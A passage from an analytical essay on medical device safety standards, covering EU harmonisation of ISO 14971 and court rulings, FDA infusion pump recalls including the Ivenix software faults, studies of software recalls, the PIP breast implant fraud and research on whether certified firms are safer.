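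According to Tinkler's account for ICON, the working group behind ISO 14971 blamed the differences on imprecise wording in the directive, and the Commission replied that only the directive's wording mattered. Neither side could force the other to give way, because the Commission could not rewrite an ISO standard and the working group could not amend a directive.

### The regulation of 2017

The deadlock ended when the EU replaced the directives. Tinkler says national standards bodies lobbied to have the new Medical Device Regulation reflect the principles of ISO 14971, and largely succeeded. The regulation requires every manufacturer to run a risk management system, with a plan for each device and updates throughout the device's life. These duties closely follow the steps of the standard.

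The regulation also defines the disputed phrase. Reducing risks "as far as possible" now means doing so "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A pump maker may therefore leave out an alarm that nurses would learn to ignore. The definition does not mention cost, so the Commission kept part of what it had wanted. A manufacturer could still object to the cost of a measure, but only by arguing that it would make the device unaffordable and so deprive patients of its benefit.

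Manufacturers could still decide how much risk was acceptable. The regulation requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from all hazards together, be "judged acceptable", but does not specify an acceptable level. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 is consistent with this, since its scope clause, reproduced by SIST (2020), still does not specify one.

BSI's *Risk management*, an excerpt from van Vroonhoven's white paper, finds no remaining deviations between the European rules and the third edition. It attributes this more to changes in the rules than to changes in the standard. Van Vroonhoven was not a neutral judge, but the text of the regulation supports this claim. In 2010 the EU objected that manufacturers could decide for themselves what risk was acceptable, but in 2017 it legally required them to follow the process in which they make that decision.

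This was only a partial defeat for the Commission. A manufacturer that ignored risk management now broke the law itself, and a notified body could demand its reasons for each choice. Manufacturers also had to weigh total risk against benefit in every case, as the annexes had stated. But legislators could have set limits for particular kinds of device, or ordered someone else to set them, and they generally did neither.

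### A court case about gravel

While device makers argued over risk, a dispute about building materials changed the legal status of all harmonised standards. Irish Asphalt had sold James Elliott Construction crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral rich in sulphur, and the pyrite damaged a building made with the rock. In 2011 the Irish High Court found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, partly because of its sulphur content. The case reached Ireland's Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether that court could interpret a harmonised standard.

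In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the European Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference. The Court based this on the standard's legal effects. A product that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the legislation, so member states must let it onto their markets and cannot add requirements of their own. The Court reached this conclusion even though manufacturers could prove conformity in other ways and a private organisation had written the standard.

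The judges also relied on the Commission's control over the drafting. The Commission had requested the standard, approved the work programme and required progress reports, and it had to confirm that the final drafts matched its request. The court called this "detailed monitoring". Without this monitoring, the argument for treating a privately written text as law would be weaker.

The Commission was also specific in its request for the gravel standard. It asked CEN to express requirements in terms of the product's performance where practicable, and generally to name only one test method for each property. CEN could name two only if it gave reasons, and normally only if one method's results could be converted into the other's. Two laboratories testing the same rock for sulphur should then reach the same verdict, but nobody had found a comparable way to measure whether a device's risks were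 as low as possible.

The ruling had limits. The presumption of conformity helps a product get onto the market but does not settle disputes between buyer and seller. An Irish court could therefore consider tests other than those named in the standard, and did not have to presume that conforming rock was fit for its purpose. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues for an even narrower reading, in which the phrase about EU law concerned only the Court of Justice's power to answer questions from national judges.

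### The right to read a standard

The Court of Justice made that narrow reading harder to defend on 5 March 2024, when it annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards. Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that had won the American case on standards incorporated into law, and the Irish group Right to Know had requested copies. The Commission had withheld them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects.

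CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judges did not question copyright in the standards. But standards bodies fund their work by selling copies, and a standard is harder to sell when anyone can request it from the Commission.

This is awkward for medical devices, where many European standards are ISO or IEC texts with a European number. If the EU must make a text free once it is cited, ISO and the IEC have a reason to object to the EU using it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the effect on the use of international standards among the current problems of the standardisation system.

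The right to read covers only standards that the Commission has cited. A patients' group can get the finished text and see that it contains no limit, but it may not be able to get the minutes that would show who opposed one. The court did not decide whether the public may see such documents, and the European Ombudsman has since raised that question with the Commission.

### How the Commission assesses a standard

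Regulation 1025/2012 sets the rules for requesting, checking and challenging harmonised standards. Under Article 10, the Commission checks whether a finished standard meets the Commission's request and the law. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after its reference is published, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

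The regulation also obliges standards bodies to encourage participation by groups other than large companies, and the EU pays four organisations to take part, none of which specifically represents patients. According to the European Commission, the EU gives an average of about €1.65 million a year to the one for small businesses, €1.37 million to the consumers' organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental one and €366,000 to the trade unions' one. The total, about €4.2 million, has to cover every field from toys to artificial intelligence.

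After the James Elliott ruling, the Commission tightened its procedures. It wrote new guidance for its officials, changed its template for requests, and moved citations from the part of the Official Journal used for announcements to the part used for legislation.

Outside consultants have done much of the technical checking of standards, using a checklist agreed between the Commission and CEN-CENELEC. Several criteria on the checklist come close to requiring that a standard encode its requirements. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible and allow objective verification. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer or its competence.

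ISO 14971 fits these criteria badly because it regulates what the manufacturer does and lets the manufacturer choose the most important number. The Commission was still able to cite it, because the 2017 regulation itself requires a risk management process and the standard describes one. The checklist can catch a standard that is vaguer than the law behind it, but it is much less useful when the law is just as vague.

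The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that was properly developed and complies with the law. It can reject a draft and explain why, but the committee has to write the next one. When the Commission relied on outside consultants, problems often emerged only at the end and led to rejections or further revisions. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, which CEN-CENELEC published, calls for replacing the consultants with a permanent team inside the Commission.

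### When citation lags

Closer checks take time, and a citation under one law does not carry over to the next. The Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, but the Commission did not publish its first list of harmonised standards for it until July. That list was short and dealt mainly with sterilisation. The Commission added the quality management standard ISO 13485 in January 2022 and ISO 14971 in May 2022. None of the three decisions included the software standard IEC 62304, which had been listed under the old directives.

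The FDA recognised the third edition of ISO 14971, and the Commission cited it 29 months later. Part of the delay came from the standards bodies. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that the first European version had no annexes linking it to any European law. CEN and CENELEC had to add them in an amendment, which left the technical content unchanged.

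A manufacturer can still follow a standard that the Commission has not cited, and might present ISO 14971 or IEC 62304 to its notified body as evidence of good current practice. But it cannot claim the presumption of conformity, so the notified body may ask it to justify its approach against each legal requirement. One notified body may accept the standard almost without question while another asks for much more justification. Large companies can handle this work more easily than small ones.

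The European Commission (2025) counts delays in setting standards among the main barriers in the EU's single market. In October 2026 it proposed a new law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the law would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Standards bodies would face clearer deadlines, and manufacturers could use interim documents to support claims of conformity while a full standard was being prepared. The public would get free access to harmonised standards through online repositories.

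Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. It will be difficult to give more groups a real say and also finish two years sooner, because the committee has to answer each group's comments.

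The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, technical requirements it adopts itself. Device law already allows them, and the Commission has used them to set minimum performance levels for certain laboratory tests, including tests for HIV. This was feasible because laboratories can run a new test on blood samples of known status and count the errors. For an infusion pump's rare dosing failures, the Commission would face the same shortage of evidence as the committee that left the limit open.

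## Infusion pumps and software recalls under the standards

Infusion pumps kept failing after ISO 14971 was published in 2000 and IEC 62304 in 2006. The FDA has described many of the faults in enough detail for readers to ask whether a standard should have prevented them. Its records are much less useful for estimating how many other faults the standards did prevent.

### The FDA's infusion pump initiative

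From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to the FDA's *White Paper* (2010). In a recall, a company removes a device or corrects it in place, often with a software update. Fourteen of the 87 recalls were Class I, the most serious category, in which using the device has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, in which the likely harm is temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

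The events included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report does not prove that the pump was at fault, and many events go unreported. The total also has to be compared with the number of pumps in use, which was more than two million in American hospitals and other healthcare settings in 2006. That gives roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. If each pump gave 100 infusions a year, as in the earlier invented example, there would be one report for every 18,000 infusions.

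The most common problems were software defects, confusing user interfaces, and mechanical or electrical failures. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others gave false alarms. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. One pump had a fault called "key bounce", which made it occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two. A nurse who typed 10 could then get 100, the same tenfold error as in the invented example.

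The FDA found such problems across manufacturers and pump types, and traced many of them to design and engineering, including some that looked like user error. It is unclear how many of the manufacturers had followed the standards. Any pump designed before May 2006 predates IEC 62304, and hospitals keep pumps for a long time. In 2020, the manufacturer BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris devices after reports of 55 injuries and one death. Some of the devices had been on the market since 2004, Fierce Biotech reported.

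The FDA admitted in 2010 that dealing with failures case by case had not worked. It published draft guidance that asked manufacturers for more engineering detail and for tests where nurses or patients would use the pump. It warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing a pump, and offered to examine manufacturers' software code before they applied for clearance. A week later it demanded that Baxter recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, because the company had long failed to correct serious problems, according to Medical Device Network.

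The agency also intended to make the new recommendations binding. It issued the 2010 text as a draft "special control" (Federal Register, 2014), which manufacturers would have had to follow or match with an equivalent measure. The FDA's final guidance of December 2014 contains only recommendations. It quotes the regulation on infusion pumps, which still classifies them under "performance standards", the heading from the 1976 law.

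### Safety assurance cases

The main new feature of the guidance was a request for a safety assurance case, a structured argument that a device is safe enough for its intended use. It consists of claims about the device, evidence for each claim, and arguments for why the evidence is good enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones, down to the level of individual tests.

For key bounce, a manufacturer might claim that one press of a key never enters two digits. It could argue that the software ignores any second signal that comes too soon after the first to be deliberate, and offer tests on new and worn keypads as evidence. A reviewer can then look for a weak step, such as testing keypads with the equivalent of one year of wear when hospitals use them for ten.

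A risk management file under ISO 14971 may contain the same tests as an assurance case, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse it. But in an assurance case, the manufacturer also has to explain why the work is sufficient. The guidance recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, and reasons for each criterion of acceptability. Even when using a recognised standard, the manufacturer should explain why it suits the pump.

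The guidance also goes further than IEC 62304 on software. It asks for static analysis of all the software in the pump system, similar to the static code review planned for IEC 62304's second edition. For each known fault left in the software, it asks the manufacturer to identify the faulty code, describe how to fix it, search for the same mistake elsewhere and explain why the fault could not cause harm.

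The FDA still set no limits. A manufacturer chooses how accurately its pump must deliver a drug and argues that this accuracy suits the drugs and patients. In the earlier example, Manufacturer A could still propose its lax limit but would have to defend it. If a standard required assurance cases, assessors could agree on whether a case had the right parts but might disagree about whether its argument was sound.

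The FDA tried assurance cases on 30 applications submitted between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps gained clearance and fewer companies withdrew their applications. The agency's own review time did not change significantly. The FDA's account does not compare injury rates in hospitals between these pumps and those cleared the old way, so it does not show whether assurance cases made pumps safer.

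The FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers that were making infusion pumps in November 2011, and says that inspection findings have since improved.

### One pump and its software faults

Ivenix had both the standards and the new guidance when it designed its Infusion System, which the FDA cleared on 7 June 2019. The company designed the pump to meet the agency's infusion pump guidelines, according to FDAnews' *FDA Clears Ivenix's Infusion Pump System*. The consultancy Innolitics' summary of the application lists software work under IEC 62304, electrical safety tests and studies of how people use the pump, but no clinical data.

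In November 2025 Fresenius Kabi, which had bought Ivenix, told hospitals to update the pump's software because of two faults. One occurred when a nurse typed a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, and the rate was above the limit in the pump's drug library, a stored list of drugs with dose limits. Pressing "Back" or "OK" then froze the screen and put the pump into an alarm state, and the nurse might have to restart the pump or fetch another. If the nurse was changing the rate of a running infusion, the patient's drug could stop. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* put the recall in Class I and said the company had reported two serious injuries linked to the faults.

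Fresenius Kabi had already recalled earlier versions of the software that January because of two other faults, described in the FDA's *Update on Alert*. The table lists each of the four faults with the closest requirement in the standards. For the first three, the closest is clause 5.5.4 of IEC 62304, which requires additional acceptance criteria for units of class C software.

| What triggers the fault | What the pump does | Closest requirement |
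|---|---|---|
| A rate with two leading zeros exceeds the drug library's limit | Freezes | Boundary conditions and fault handling (IEC 62304, clause 5.5.4) |
| Staff pause the sound of an alarm 70 times or more | Stops working | Use of memory and other resources (IEC 62304, clause 5.5.4), if the pauses gradually used them up |
| A nurse starts a secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one ends | Later resumes the primary drug and may give too much | Correct sequence of events (IEC 62304, clause 5.5.4) |
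| The pump runs for long periods on battery, especially a heavily used one | May overstate the remaining charge and shut down without the usual warnings | Hazard identification and information collected after sale (ISO 14971, clauses 5.4 and 10) |

Fresenius Kabi said the faults could cause serious harm or death, so the software presumably belonged in class C, where clause 5.5.4 applies. But the clause only lists topics, and the manufacturer adds criteria "as appropriate". A company could test rates just below, at and just above the drug library's limit, always typing them in the normal way, and record that it had covered boundary conditions. Two assessors could both accept that record. The clause also covers only single units, while a fault like the freeze may arise only when several units work together. The manufacturer decides what to test in the combined units and the complete system,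 too.

The risk analysis offered another chance to catch the freeze. In 2010 the FDA had publicly described a pump that turned one zero into two, and its 2014 guidance listed a user who "double-strikes a key" among the causes of wrong settings. A careful analyst could have asked what the Ivenix pump would do with an extra zero, but no clause specifically required that question.

Another possible explanation is that the company did the required work badly. FDA inspectors visited the Massachusetts factory in August and September 2023, and the agency issued its *Warning Letter* (2024) the following January. RegDataLab, which republishes the FDA's inspection data, lists citations for missing or inadequate risk analysis and for poor procedures on design changes. According to MedTech Dive, the inspectors also found that the company took too long to complete investigations. The inspectors applied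 the FDA's own quality rule of the time, but ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 require much the same work. The published records don't show whether better risk analysis would have found these four faults.

The sequence of updates is also worrying, because each round of testing evidently missed something serious. An earlier Class I recall had replaced version 5.8.0 with 5.9.1, according to FDAnews' *Fresenius Kabi’s Ivenix Infusion System Gets Another Class I Recall*. Version 5.10 then replaced the 5.9 series, and 5.10.2 replaced 5.10. The updates did not necessarily introduce new faults, since the last two recalls also covered older versions. In 2026 the company issued another Class I correction for the same pumps, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*.

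### What recall studies have found

A single pump cannot show which faults are common, but three studies of FDA records give a broader picture: Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001); a 2013 study by Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues; and Chen, Teng and colleagues' *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

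| Study | Recalls covered | Basis for calling a recall software-related | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and Kuhn | 1983–1997 | Descriptions of the problem and its cause | 165 of 2,792 (6%) in 1983–1991 |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 2006–2011 | Keyword search, then manual review | 778 of 5,294 (15%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 2024, only devices cleared as equivalent to existing ones | Cause recorded in the FDA's database | 3,715 of 43,100 (9%) |

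Wallace and Kuhn found 383 software recalls over the whole period they studied, on devices from insulin pumps to ultrasound scanners. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. Wallace and Kuhn could classify the fault in 342 cases. Faulty logic accounted for 43% of these and wrong calculations for 24%, but mistakes in the requirements accounted for only 4%.

That last figure may be compatible with Leveson and Turner's view that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, although the two seem to conflict. Many recall records did not show whether a programmer had made a mistake or nobody had specified what the device should do, and Wallace and Kuhn classified most of those cases as logic faults. Leveson and Turner were also writing about accidents, while these recalls involved no serious harm.

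Only about 10% of the faults came from losing track of versions, overlooking the effects of a change, or neglecting quality procedures. These are the areas where IEC 62304's requirements are easiest to check. The standard's effect on errors of logic and calculation depends on how good the manufacturer's tests are.

Wallace and Kuhn's most useful result, which concerns testing, is that a single condition or two conditions together triggered all but three of the 109 failures whose triggers were recorded. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude was set to zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

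This matters because it is feasible to test every pair of settings but not every full combination. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations. But it has only 19,000 pairs of settings, because there are 190 ways to choose two inputs and 100 combinations of settings for each choice. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 pairs. A method that the researchers cite covers all 19,000 pairs in 180 tests.

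A standard could require manufacturers to test every pair of settings, and assessors could check with ordinary tools whether they had done so. But the assessors would still depend on the manufacturer's list of settings. Such tests would have exposed the Ivenix freeze only if that list had included entering a number with two leading zeros.

Alemzadeh and colleagues started with 13,413 database records and merged those that gave the same reason for recall, because a fault in several models can produce several entries. They searched the resulting 5,294 recalls for computer-related terms, reviewed the matches by hand and identified 1,210 failures of computer-based devices. These included hardware and battery faults as well as the 778 software faults.

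Software caused 64% of the computer-related recalls, but those recalls covered only 19% of the recalled devices. Problems with hardware, batteries, sensors and displays accounted for 57% of the devices, and a software standard cannot do much about most of those problems.

The researchers judged 197 of the recalls to be safety-critical. Fifteen of these affected about 945,000 infusion pumps. In the separate database of adverse events, the researchers linked 23 deaths and 574 injuries to computer-related problems with pumps. The FDA's figure of more than 500 deaths does not conflict with this, because it covers slightly different years and all kinds of pump problems, but the difference shows how much the total depends on what is counted. The database also misses a lot. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 142 malware infections affecting medical devices between 2009 and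 2011, none of which appeared in the database.

The researchers concluded that many of the recalled devices either had faulty safety mechanisms or had been designed without anyone identifying the safety problem. The recall records do not show whether the companies skipped the relevant steps of ISO 14971 or followed them and missed the problem. The researchers suspected that the methods themselves were at fault, because traditional techniques examine the reliability of single components and can miss dangerous interactions between them, and ISO 14971 does not require newer techniques.

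Chen and colleagues have the largest sample but less information about each recall. They relied on the cause recorded in the database, which comes mainly from the manufacturer. For a quarter of the recalls, that cause was "other" or still under investigation. They also searched the records for the word "software" and found 9,639 recalls, or 22% of the total, compared with 9% by recorded cause. They do not describe merging entries about the same fault, so their total is not comparable with the 5,294 reported by Alemzadeh and colleagues.

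The 878 AI devices in the study's sample had 162 recalls, 46% of which had a software cause. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, another study from 2025, found that only 40 of 691 AI devices had been recalled, but those 40 had 113 recalls in all. Three-quarters of those recalls involved software problems, such as lost scans or wrong doses. Neither study can show whether AI devices are more dangerous than others, because many AI devices are new and the studies do not measure how often doctors use them.

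### Why recall counts cannot measure a standard's effect

Companies carried out 153 computer-related recalls in 2006, the year IEC 62304 appeared, and 319 in 2011. Software's share of all recalls had also risen since the 1980s. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the standard made devices worse.

The obvious alternative explanation is that devices contained more software. Wallace and Kuhn already suspected this in the 1990s, when the amount of software in consumer products was doubling every two or three years. Suppose that 1,000 types of device contain software and 50 of them have a recall in a year. Ten years later there are 4,000 types, and a new standard has halved the chance of a recall for each. Recalls will have doubled to 100 a year, even though the standard worked well.

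Reporting changed too. In 2010 the FDA began a programme to improve the recall process, and annual recalls rose by 97% between the 2003 and 2012 fiscal years, according to ECA Academy's *FDA publishes Medical Device Recall Report*. MedTech Intelligence's *Trends in Medical Device Recalls* cites a 2018 FDA report that the agency had increased device inspections by 46% since 2007, and notes that the agency had paid particular attention to whether companies properly report recalls and adverse events. It adds that the recall rate fell after adjusting for industry growth. That is more encouraging than the raw count, but it doesn't show that standards caused the fall.

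To isolate a standard's effect, researchers would need similar devices made without it, and the United States has few if any. The FDA has had legally binding rules on device design since 1997, and it asks for much the same software documents whether or not a manufacturer declares conformity to IEC 62304. Researchers could compare companies that declare conformity with those that do not, but the first group may have more money and experience.

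Such comparisons can be misleading because the FDA reviews the riskiest devices most strictly. RAPS reported on a study in which 35% of high-risk devices had a recall by July 2025, mostly for causes that predated approval. That rate doesn't show that strict review causes recalls, since these devices were dangerous to begin with.

Comparisons within a group of similar devices are more promising. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 AI devices and found that those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This may only be because careless companies both publish less and make more mistakes. A study comparing devices with and without a declared standard could be confounded in the same way, but it would still be better than a yearly total.

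A recall can also be a sign that a company is doing its job. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for problems after sale, and those that look harder will find more. Fresenius Kabi announced the January 2025 Ivenix recall before it had reported any injuries from those faults, whereas Baxter's long failure to correct its pumps ended only when the FDA intervened. Class I recalls rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025. According to RAPS, an FDA official told a conference that the agency was happy to see companies find and report problems themselves but would like the numbers to "drop a bit".

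How quickly recalls enter the records could also depend on how busy the FDA's staff are that year. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that the agency does not have enough staff to oversee recalls.

Injuries per million infusions would be a better measure than recalls, if hospitals counted them the same way for every pump. Networked pumps could supply the number of infusions, since systems like Ivenix already produce reports on their use. The injuries are harder to count. A patient on an opioid pump may stop breathing because of the pump, the prescription or the illness, and someone has to work out which before counting the injury against the pump.

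## Breast implants from a certified factory, and studies of certified firms

Recall counts can't show whether standards make devices safer. Another approach is to look at firms that an outsider has certified as compliant. A device maker's certificate usually covers its quality management system, most often under ISO 13485. This standard requires a company to document its procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints, and to keep records showing that it follows them. Implant makers must also be able to trace the materials in their implants. A certifier audits the company before issuing the certificate and normally once a year afterwards.

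The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) passed 12 notified-body audits of this kind in a row between July 1997 and January 2010. For much of that time, it filled breast implants with silicone not intended for medical use.

### The PIP fraud

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. The design file named a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. According to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a report by the French device regulator Afssaps, nearly all the gel PIP used was different from the one in the file. The company mixed most of it from other suppliers' raw materials. An employee later told the regulator that PIP had no written procedure for making this gel, although written procedures are the core of a certified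 quality system.

Several authorities checked the company before anyone found the fraud.

| Date | Who checked | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to January 2010 | TÜV Rheinland | The quality system, in 12 audits | Approval every time |
| May 2000 | FDA | The factory | A warning letter about manufacturing practice, which the French authorities did not know about |
| June 2001 | Afssaps | The factory, including some batch records | One batch mixed in the wrong proportions, and no gel except NuSil's |
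| By April 2003 | Afssaps' laboratory | Sample implants | Only NuSil gel |
| 2007 | TÜV Rheinland, at the request of the British regulator, the MHRA | Late reports of incidents | Individual mistakes by competent staff |
| March 2010 | Afssaps | The factory | Fraud |

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks, because PIP could have picked good implants for the test. In June 2001 Afssaps had asked the company to send it five.

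Injury reports gave little warning for years. By the end of 2009, surgeons had reported 78 ruptures to Afssaps among about 73,000 PIP silicone implants sold, or 0.11%. One competitor had a higher rate. Although PIP was dishonest, its own reports were a better warning than the surgeons'. Including them would have raised the total to 448 ruptures, or 0.61%. The agency left them out of its comparison because most other manufacturers reported nothing, and it attributed the difference to over-reporting by PIP.

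The British regulator, the MHRA, suspected a problem with PIP's implants but was looking at the wrong part. In *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants*, a British government review, Howe (2012) counted more than 20 letters in which the MHRA asked PIP to clarify incidents or expressed concern about them. One surgeon told the MHRA that "countless" PIP implants had broken in the hand during demonstrations to patients. The MHRA thought the shell might be weak where a patch sealed the filling hole. PIP usually replied that surgeons could have damaged the implants.

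In France, surgeons' reports rose from eight in 2007 to 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. In November 2009, Afssaps received a tip with photographs of raw-material containers that did not come from NuSil. It questioned PIP, whose answers in January 2010 mentioned only NuSil gel. TÜV audited the factory later that month and again found the quality system compliant. Afssaps noticed that some of PIP's documents did not match and in March sent an inspector, who found the fraud on the second day.

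Sales stopped at the end of that month. By the end of 2012, women in France had reported 3,263 ruptured implants, according to ANSM (2013), the agency that replaced Afssaps. Some of the increase was predictable because the implants were older and doctors were now looking for ruptures. But many of the failures reported after the alert had happened in 2008 and 2009, when surgeons could have reported them. Tests found no sign that the gel damaged genes, but they found that it could irritate tissue and that it varied from batch to batch.

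### Standard, audit or incentives?

The written requirements were good enough to catch this fraud. The design file named the approved gel, and a laboratory could distinguish that gel from PIP's own, so two competent assessors who tested the same fraudulent implant would have agreed that it did not match the file. PIP also falsified the records it had to keep of its materials, and a longer standard would mostly have required more records that PIP could falsify.

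The audits were the weaker part, because they relied on what the company chose to show. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

To illustrate such a check with invented figures, suppose a factory makes 10,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, so it needs three tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show that it bought only one tonne from the approved supplier, the auditor should ask where the other two came from. The company could forge the invoices as well, but the auditor could check them by asking the supplier how much gel it sold to the company.

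TÜV had no general duty to make this check. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the device directive did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law. That did not settle much for the patients, because national courts had already disagreed about what certifiers had to do (van Leeuwen, 2017, *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*).

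It is debatable whether TÜV had enough evidence to trigger the stronger duty. The concerns it received in 2007 were about the quality and timing of PIP's incident reports, and nobody had yet mentioned the gel. But when a company is slow to explain why its implants break, it is reasonable to look more closely, and testing a few implants from the warehouse would have cost little.

Unannounced visits might not have been enough. Afssaps doubted that one would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud, and it announced its own successful inspection five days ahead. (The British review calls the inspection unannounced, but Afssaps carried it out and is more likely to be right.) The Afssaps inspector had a photograph of the wrong containers, which TÜV's auditors apparently lacked.

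The EU's 2017 device regulation closed several of these gaps. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities of those materials a company bought or made with the number of devices it finished.

The effect of incentives is harder to judge. A manufacturer could choose among more than 80 notified bodies across Europe, so one that insisted on seeing invoices might have lost clients to others that did not. This competition may have made auditors less curious, but the law required so little of them that competition isn't needed to explain what happened.

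The public regulator, Afssaps, had the equivalent of five full-time device inspectors for several thousand companies in 2009, and it did not receive TÜV's annual reports on PIP. Surgeons had little encouragement to report problems. One who emailed the agency in November 2008 waited more than 15 months for a reply.

The two official reviews drew different conclusions. Howe found nothing to suggest that the European system was fundamentally unsound, because even exhaustive testing before sale would not have stopped a company from changing the gel afterwards. Afssaps concluded that certification, and especially the oversight of notified bodies, was not enough to ensure the safety of such products. Howe is right about testing before sale, but his point is also a good reason to test products after sale, which supports Afssaps' conclusion. Neither review was independent, because Howe was a health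 minister reviewing his own department and its regulator, and Afssaps was describing its own inspections.

### Do certified firms do better?

PIP shows that a certified company can be dishonest, but one case can't show how certified companies behave on average. To learn that, researchers have to compare many certified companies with similar uncertified ones. The best studies concern two standards from outside the device industry: ISO 9001, the general quality standard that ISO 13485 is based on, and OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard.

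Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. They matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, and followed both groups. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived also grew faster and paid better than surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

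Matching can only account for what the researchers can measure. Good managers or a large new customer may make a company more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. The outcomes are also poor measures of product safety, because a firm can grow and treat its workers well while its products stay as dangerous as before.

The evidence on workplace safety is more direct, because the researchers measured injuries, which the standard is meant to reduce. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 300 of the workplaces were certified to OHSAS 18001, according to BSI.

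They found that certified workplaces had fewer injuries than comparable ones even before certification. This is a selection effect, since safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore overstate how much the standard improves safety.

To separate the two, the researchers matched each certified workplace with others that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how their injury rates changed. Suppose both groups start with 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a few years later the uncertified group has 4.5 and the certified group has 3.6. The certified group's rate would probably have fallen to 4.5 anyway, so only the further drop from 4.5 to 3.6, or 20%, counts as the effect of certification.

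Those figures are invented, but Viswanathan and colleagues did estimate 20% for all injuries and illnesses, and 24% for cases serious enough to move a worker to another job or restrict their duties. This is the strongest evidence that a certified process can improve a safety outcome, but other explanations remain possible. If a new manager arrives who cares about safety, the workplace may get both a certificate and fewer injuries, and the improvement would be counted as an effect of certification. Employers also report the injuries themselves, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety.

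BSI, which sells this kind of certification, says the research was able to "conclusively prove" that such a standard makes workplaces safer. That claim is too strong because the companies in the study chose whether to be certified.

Two other studies found similar results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved more than expected after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a problem at one step quickly affects the next. This would fit with the standard helping companies coordinate, but companies may instead seek certification when they are already improving.

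*Enhancing OSH Performance* provides weaker evidence. It used data from 100 organisations and a survey of 151 people, and found fewer injuries and deaths at organisations certified to ISO 45001, the successor to OHSAS 18001. Its comparison of certified and uncertified organisations may reflect the same selection effect that Viswanathan and colleagues found.

Together, these studies make it plausible that certification modestly improves workplace safety on average. An average is of limited use to a patient with a particular implant, because a certificate can be a good sign for most companies and worthless for the one that forges its records. Employers also pay for many workplace injuries through insurance, lost time and legal claims, whereas a device maker may never hear about a patient its product has harmed.

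### Testing the software standards

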